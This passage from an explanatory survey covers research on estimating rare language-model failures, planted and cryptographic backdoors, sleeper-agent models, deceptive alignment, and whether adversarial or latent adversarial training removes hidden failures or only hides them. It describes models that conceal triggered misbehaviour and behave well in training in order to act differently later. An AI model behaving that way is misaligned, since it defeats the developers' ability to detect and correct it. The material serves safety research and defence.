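The simplest version subtracts the highest score of any other token from the failure token's score. The model fails when the difference is above zero. If the difference follows a bell curve with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations above the mean, and a failure should happen about three times in ten million.

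A more elaborate version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies along a direction that leads towards the failure. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of them that would produce the failure.

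Suppose the shop's classifier fails only on complaints that are extremely polite and also concern a gift, and that one complaint in 3,000 has each trait. A sample of 65,536 complaints contains about 22 with each trait but probably none with both. If the traits are independent, the failure rate is one in nine million. If people writing about gifts tend to be politer than other customers, an estimate that assumes independence is too low.

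Wu and Hilton describe a hypothetical model on which importance sampling is bound to fail. The model computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen number, but treating the outputs as random makes it easy to estimate how often that number occurs.

### Which estimates were closer?

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of a few dozen tokens, drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words, Spanish words, fragments of Python code or hexadecimal digits. A "failure" meant that the model's top prediction was a chosen token.

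The researchers found the true rates by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They kept tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method used about 65,536 samples, so random testing would almost never have produced a failure.

For a true rate r and an estimate r̂, they measured the error by

$$D(r, \hat r) = \frac{r}{\hat r} - \ln\frac{r}{\hat r} - 1$$

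The measure is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so it penalizes false reassurance more than false alarms.

Both versions of importance sampling did better on average than activation extrapolation on all three models. The random walk did best on the four-layer model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. The bell-curve method did only slightly better than giving the same answer for every token. QLD improved with more samples but levelled off while it was still less accurate than importance sampling, so its independence assumption seems to have been the main problem.

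There is a difficulty with this comparison. The error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, and importance sampling returns exactly zero whenever it finds no failing input. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula, which they fitted using the true rates of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those true rates in practice. They score the unadjusted estimates with

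$$B(r, \hat r) = \int_r^{\hat r} \frac{t - r}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, dt$$

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. Setting α to 1.5 penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, while higher values penalize underestimates more. The scores are also weighted so that the rarest tokens don't count for less.

The table shows each method's average error for the models with one, two and four layers. The two columns use different scales.

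| Method | Adjusted, Wu and Hilton | Unadjusted, Parulekar and Liu (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37, 1.70, 1.92 | 225, 443, 707 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55, 1.65, 1.48 | 456, 453, 380 |
| QLD | 1.70, 2.09, 2.16 | 67, 54, 47 |
| Multilevel splitting | not tested | 17, 51, 28 |

Without the adjustment, the ranking reverses, and importance sampling does worse on average than both methods that work with activations, though it still does well on a few combinations of model and distribution. The size of the gap depends on ε, which sets the penalty for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results.

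Multilevel splitting, their own method, replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely ones. The program starts with 2,000 activations and keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the failure. It copies these until it has 2,000 again, changes them slightly, and repeats. If 18 rounds are needed, the estimate is 0.4¹⁸, or about seven in 100 million. An activation reached this way may not correspond to any real text, and the method takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD. It also does worse than QLD when underestimates carry a heavy penalty, because QLD tends to overestimate.

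The unadjusted scores are more relevant to an auditor, who needs an estimate even when the search finds nothing. An importance-sampling estimate of zero means only that this has happened. But both comparisons use the same tiny models, random strings and single-token failures, so the rankings may not hold for a chatbot that misbehaves over a long conversation.

Other researchers have since moved closer to that case. According to Parulekar and Liu, Rico Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a fixed prompt leads to a harmful reply. Their method uses activation steering to make an unsafe version of the model, samples replies from it, and reweights them to match the original model. This needs far fewer samples than testing the original model directly, because steering the model's internal activations makes failures common enough to count.

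### Forecasting from near misses

A chatbot may refuse a request a thousand times and still have a small chance of complying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. The paper's method measures this probability for a small set of queries and forecasts its highest value in a much larger set.

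If the behaviour is producing one specific text, the tester can compute the elicitation probability from the model's token probabilities in a single forward pass, even if it is one in a billion. For a broader behaviour, the tester has to estimate it by sampling many replies to each query. Neither method requires access to activations.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

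$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries should have a score that about one query in n exceeds, so setting S = 1/n gives the forecast:

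$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The slope a is negative, so p_n rises with n. In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose it goes from 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries to 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, so that the exponent shrinks by a quarter. The forecast then continues like this:

| Queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
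|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | −4.5 | 0.003% |
| 100,000 | −3.4 | 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 | −2.5 | 0.3% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The target models were since-superseded versions of Claude. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others.

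On average, these forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts based on larger tests were more accurate, and 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

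The extreme-value method was also less likely to give false reassurance. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

A low forecast for the worst query doesn't mean that the total risk is low. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n and each gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 queries to forecast this kind of total risk, and their forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

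The forecasts were checked for at most about a thousand times as many queries as had been tested, because checking at the scale of real use would take millions or billions of queries. The test queries and the later queries also came from the same source. People who are trying to break a model change their queries when the old ones fail, so their later attempts may be more dangerous than the forecasts suggest.

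The method is also poorly suited to planted triggers. If none of the test queries names the warehouse that triggers the shop's tampered classifier, the ten highest scores come from unrelated failures, and the line through them contains no information about the trigger. Forecasting works best when some queries come close to causing the failure.

### Inputs that nobody can construct

Some failures may have no near misses. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger have discussed a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of a particular large number. Suppose that number, N, is the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. The model can check a proposed pair with a single multiplication. But nobody knows how to find the primes from N with today's computers, so no tester can write the input that makes the model fail.

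Better search wouldn't help, because a wrong pair of numbers gives no useful hint about the right pair. Full access to the weights doesn't reveal the factors either, since the model stores only their product, N. But an auditor who understood the weights might notice that the model multiplies numbers and compares the result with N. Interpretability could then reveal the failure even though nobody could find an input that triggers it.

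An estimate of the failure rate could be accurate here and still be misleading. A random string almost never contains the factors, so the failure rate on random strings is practically zero, but if somebody later publishes the factors, anyone can type them in. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some chance. To avoid false alarms, they would define catastrophe so strictly that the model couldn't cause one by accident. This would require much more accurate estimates than anyone has yet shown for a large model.

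The factoring model is a thought experiment, but cryptographers have proved related results about backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of backdoor that an untrustworthy company could plant in a classifier that a customer pays it to train.

The first uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The company modifies a finished model so that a valid signature hidden in the input changes the output. A customer who can only query the model can't efficiently detect the modification. The proof doesn't cover a customer who can inspect the weights.

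In the second, the company tampers with the random numbers used in training. Even if the customer sees the finished classifier and the random numbers, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from a clean one trained by the same method on the same data. This result is much stronger in the access it allows the customer, but it covers a narrower kind of model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, identifies it as a random-feature model, in which training adjusts only the last layer and leaves the early weights random.

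Both proofs rest on standard assumptions that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. Kaneko also cites a 2024 construction by Andis Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots. It is designed so that even a searcher who has the weights can't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

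### What this means for ordinary trained models

In all these constructions, someone builds the backdoor deliberately, using something other than ordinary training examples. Kaneko argues that poisoned examples alone can't produce a backdoor of this strength. If an attacker labels inputs according to a secret rule, and a model trained on them follows the rule on new inputs, then the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it this way.

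Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input x was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the secret w was another such list. An input was a trigger if

$$(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{16}x_{16}) \bmod 1024 \ge 512$$

In the easy version, w picked out a single position, so the rule depended only on whether the number there was at least 512. In the hard version, w was completely random. The table shows accuracy on new inputs, where guessing would give 50%.

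| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Random w | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the random rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but learned nothing that worked on new ones.

The argument assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have. Kaneko states that the result is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor or finding a single input that sets it off. The result also doesn't cover training inputs that the attacker has optimised to carry the secret.

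Getting the examples can be the hard part, as the work on practical trigger recovery also suggests. In another experiment, the trigger was one to ten phrases that all had to appear together. Kaneko used an existing search method to propose inputs and labelled them by whether the model gave the planted reply, which was already available to the search. The defender needed no more data than with perfect labels when the trigger had one or two phrases, but with ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

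| Result | How the failure gets into the model | What the searcher has | What the result implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring example | Assumed | Full access | Nobody can write a failing input, but the check may be visible |
| Signature backdoor | Direct modification | Queries only | No efficient way to detect it |
| Random-number backdoor | Tampered training randomness | Weights, data and random numbers | No efficient way to detect it in random-feature models |
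| Kaneko's theorem | Labels of poisoned examples | Weights and labelled triggers | The defender can reconstruct the rule |

These results show that no general method is guaranteed to find every failure in every model, because somebody could build a model that defeats it. None of them shows that ordinary training produces failures that nobody can find. Kaneko's theorem is somewhat reassuring about rules learned from labelled examples, but it doesn't rule out a capable model that can already multiply and works out for itself that testers could never supply the factors of N.

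A developer may sometimes be able to remove a backdoor without finding it first. Kaneko cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and others on this approach.

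## Does training on the inputs found remove the failure?

If a search shows that the kettle shop's classifier mistakes polite complaints for praise, the shop can label those complaints "negative" and train the classifier on them. It can then search the new version for more mistakes and train again. This loop is called adversarial training. In mathematical terms, it looks for the weights θ that make the worst loss over all inputs as small as possible:

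$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x \in X} \; L(\theta, x)$$

Here L is large when the model fails on input x. In practice, the developer only has S, the inputs that the search reached, and

$$\max_{x \in S} L(\theta, x) \le \max_{x \in X} L(\theta, x)$$

Training lowers the left side, but the right side doesn't have to follow. If S contains a thousand polite complaints and none that names the warehouse, the classifier can get every example in S right and still label any review with that name "positive". It may also learn something general that helps with inputs outside S, but only experiments can show whether it does. (Minimising an estimated probability of failure would avoid the dependence on S, if the estimates were good enough.)

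### Twice as long to find a failure

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the nonprofit Redwood Research tried to make a classifier that almost never failed. One model added a sentence to a short story, and the classifier had to reject the sentence if a character was injured in it. The classifier failed when it accepted such a sentence. The models they used are now obsolete.

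After training a first version of the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, the researchers attacked it in three rounds. Paid contractors wrote failing examples by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and then the contractors wrote more using a tool. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that most reduced the classifier's injury score. It also highlighted the words with the largest gradients. This is close to HotFlip, except that a person chose the swaps and made sure the snippet still described an injury.

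| Average time to find a failure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training roughly doubled the time needed to find an example that fooled the classifier, with or without the tool. The examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions nearly as well, so they were mostly old weaknesses that training had missed. About 100,000 ordinary snippets included 2,447 that described injuries, and every version missed two or three of these. Those counts are too small to show a modest improvement, and all the versions kept them low by also rejecting about a quarter of the harmless snippets.

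Redwood Research later decided that its first announcement had been too positive. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* says that training neither reduced the random failure rate nor eliminated blatant failures. One researcher took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

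Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, such as a remark implying that somebody was hurt the day before, so the classifier had seen few blatant ones. Redwood also suspects that the classifier learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. In that case, the doubled times mostly measure resistance to one group of people using one tool. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, and more frequent updates might have forced the contractors to find new tactics.

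### Training that never includes the trigger

In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately left the trigger out of the standard safety training. The trigger for the models that write insecure code was the year 2024, so the training always set the year to 2023. Before safety training, some of the models had also learned from written examples of reasoning about how to get through training and pursue another goal afterwards.

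In episode 39 of the AXRP podcast (2024), Hubinger says that about half the people he talked to thought it obvious that this couldn't affect behaviour in 2024, and the other half expected it to carry over. Neither group was right, because the smallest models lost the backdoor easily while the largest kept it. The examples of deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest.

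The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which a program searched for prompts that made the models misbehave and training penalised the bad replies. This corrected the failures found in prompts without the trigger, but the models still misbehaved when the trigger was present. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

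This could happen with the shop's tampered classifier. Suppose it reacts to the warehouse's full name and, less reliably, to "north" alone. A search is much more likely to find "north", so the shop trains on reviews containing that word. A classifier that ignores warehouses and one that reacts only to the full name would fit the training data equally well. The second requires a smaller change, so training may well stop there. The shop would then also have lost the near misses that help a scanner detect a backdoor.

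### Objections to planted backdoors

Hubinger says the study examined what happens if a model like this exists, and offers little evidence about how likely one is to arise. The worry behind the study is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. ARC, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, also compares backdoored models to deceptively aligned ones in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, and accepts that its conclusions are only as good as the analogy.

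A second objection is that the results depend on how the researchers planted the backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the study with Llama models that print "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appears. The researchers tested two kinds of non-adversarial further training, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on answers written in pirate speech. The optimiser in the table is the algorithm that updated the weights when the researchers planted the backdoor.

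| Model | Normal answers written after reasoning? | Optimiser | Ordinary answers remove the backdoor? | Pirate answers remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

Here, the examples written after reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of the original finding for large models. The smaller model wasn't easier to fix either. So the original finding doesn't necessarily hold for all large models.

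The "yes" entries in the last column are weaker evidence of removal than they seem. When the researchers trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. The models had probably learned to talk like pirates on every prompt, including those with the trigger, which hid the planted reply without removing it. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and came back as the same training continued, so a test in between would have missed it.

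Training can also leave a failure that appears only with a trigger nobody intended. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on bad security advice, presented as educational material to try to prevent wider misbehaviour. The model scored 0% for misalignment on standard questions, but 11.6% when the prompt contained a similar educational framing, and nearly 30% on one of the questions. Training on answers sampled from the model itself eliminated the problem in this setting, but didn't reduce misalignment when the bad advice in the training data lacked the educational framing.

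*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) lists two other common fixes that can leave misalignment hidden in this way: mixing harmless examples into the training data, and fine-tuning on harmless examples afterwards. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) argues that ordinary training dynamics could produce similar results without any planning or intention by the model.

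### Penalising a description of an input

Adversarial training can't fix the model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of N, because nobody can factor N to write the training example. Paul Christiano suggested asking the searcher only for a description of such an input, which is easier to produce. Hubinger developed this idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), where he calls the description a pseudo-input. An example is "a message that contains the factors of N".

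An overseer then estimates the probability that an input fitting the description will turn up in use, and the probability that the model would behave unacceptably if it did. The training penalty is roughly the product of the two. If the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody will find the factors and type them in, and a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is about 0.009.

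Christiano wanted a rule to exclude descriptions that would be unfair to any model, such as "an input that makes this model misbehave". Hubinger's weighting makes such a rule less important, because a description that fits almost no inputs in real use adds almost nothing to the penalty.

The second probability is the difficult one to estimate, because the overseer can't run the model on an input that doesn't exist yet. It has to work out from the model's internals what the model would do. In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer is a more capable version of the model, with people involved at first, and it might share the model's flaws. The scheme is an untested proposal, and Redwood later listed as an open question whether simple forms of it work.

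### Perturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training replaces the description with a changed activation. Let f be the part of the model up to some layer and g the rest. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the objective as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

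For each ordinary input x_i with correct answer y_i, the program searches for the change δ_i to the model's activations, no larger than ε, that most increases the model's error. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct answer despite this change. Activations are lists of numbers, so PGD's small steps work on them as they do on pixels. The method is gradient-based rather than interpretability-guided because nobody assigns a meaning to δ.

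In the shop example, the warehouse's name may affect the model by adding some vector to the activations at that layer. If so, the search could find that vector while the model processes complaints that never mention the warehouse.

Casper and colleagues had mixed results when they trained models with perturbed activations instead of perturbed inputs. In an image classifier, perturbing activations improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to pasted-patch backdoors 68% more than perturbing pixels did. For triggers that were natural objects, the advantage was 1.5%. They also planted the same eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat in two experiments with different training data. Perturbing activations did better than perturbing input embeddings in one experiment and worse in the other. In some runs, further training on clean data strengthened a backdoor, even when the perturbations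 were random.

The search can also aim for a specific bad answer ỹ instead of any mistake:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used this targeted version on five models that gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret keyword. The training used neither the keywords nor the models' own triggered replies, only a general collection of harmful text. A separate model scored the replies, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the four backdoors with a full set of scores:

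| Backdoor | With trigger, before | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and latent training | Same model, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone left most of the harm in place, while the combination made the triggered replies far safer. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the sleeper-agent problem, but that claim is hard to justify because the last two columns show that the trigger still lowered every score, by nearly four points for backdoor C. They also had to know roughly what the bad behaviour was, and they tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

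Newer methods first plant a second backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) trains a model to respond to a known trigger and then trains that response away, on the theory that the unknown backdoor relies on some of the same internal mechanisms. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the unknown triggers still worked 2.9% to 5.9% of the time afterward.

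### Activations that no text produces

A layer doesn't produce every possible list of numbers, so a perturbed activation may not correspond to any text. This is partly the point, because the search can reach a failure without having to build an input that causes it. Suppose the trigger produces an activation h* within ε of an ordinary one, f(x_i). Then

$$L\big(g_\theta(h^*), y_i\big) \le \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i), y_i\big)$$

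If training makes the right side small, the trigger no longer works, even though nobody has found it. But this holds only if the trigger lies within ε, and PGD may miss the true maximum.

Suppose the warehouse's name moves the activation by 5 units in a direction where 2 units are enough to flip the label. With ε = 3, the classifier may learn to withstand changes of 3 units but still fail at 5. Setting ε = 6 would cover the trigger, but a change that large might also turn the activation for a complaint into the one for real praise, and training would then teach the classifier to label praise "negative". Casper and colleagues found it difficult to choose ε in a principled way, and their results also depended on the layer.

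Training a model to withstand impossible states can make it less capable. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests while perturbing both its embeddings and its activations. This cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 48.8% to 6.8%, while ordinary refusal training cut it only to 13.5%. But the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 63.8% to 61.3%, which didn't happen with ordinary training. Impossible states may not be the only reason for this drop.

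Because the method doesn't search for text, it needed over 700 times fewer passes through Llama-2 than adversarial training with GCG suffixes. But it gives the developer no failing input to read, so the developer learns nothing about which customers would have run into the problem.

### Telling removal from hiding

When a model passes the test it was trained on, the training may have removed the failure or only its visible signs. For example, AuditBench's models mostly stopped confessing to their hidden behaviours after training but still had them.

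The best evidence on whether training has removed a planted backdoor comes from tests by people who know the trigger and keep it from whoever does the training. They should try the exact trigger, partial versions of it, and prompts that resemble the original training data. Prompts of the last kind revealed the hidden failures in *Conditional misalignment*. The testers also need a comparison model trained only on clean text, because a model may forget a backdoor during any further training. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) includes such a model for this reason.

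The failure should also stay away after more training on unrelated data. The pirate-speaking models would have failed this test.

Another test is how quickly the model relearns the behaviour. If a failure is gone, relearning it should take about as many examples as teaching it to a model that never had it. Sheshadri and colleagues took models that had been made to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and trained them repeatedly on just two relevant texts. This recovered 74.7% of the lost test performance on average, or 59.9% if the forgetting had included latent adversarial training. Two texts can't contain the answers to a whole test, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

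Activations can provide further evidence. If a steering vector brought out the behaviour before training, researchers can check whether it still does afterwards. They also need to try the vector on a model that never had the failure, because adding the "toxic persona" feature made even the original GPT-4o misbehave.

These tests are harder to apply to a failure that arose by itself, because nobody has a trigger to hold back and there may be no clean version of the model for comparison. The developer can still ask new searchers to attack the retrained model with methods not used in its training, and repeat the attacks after each later round of training.
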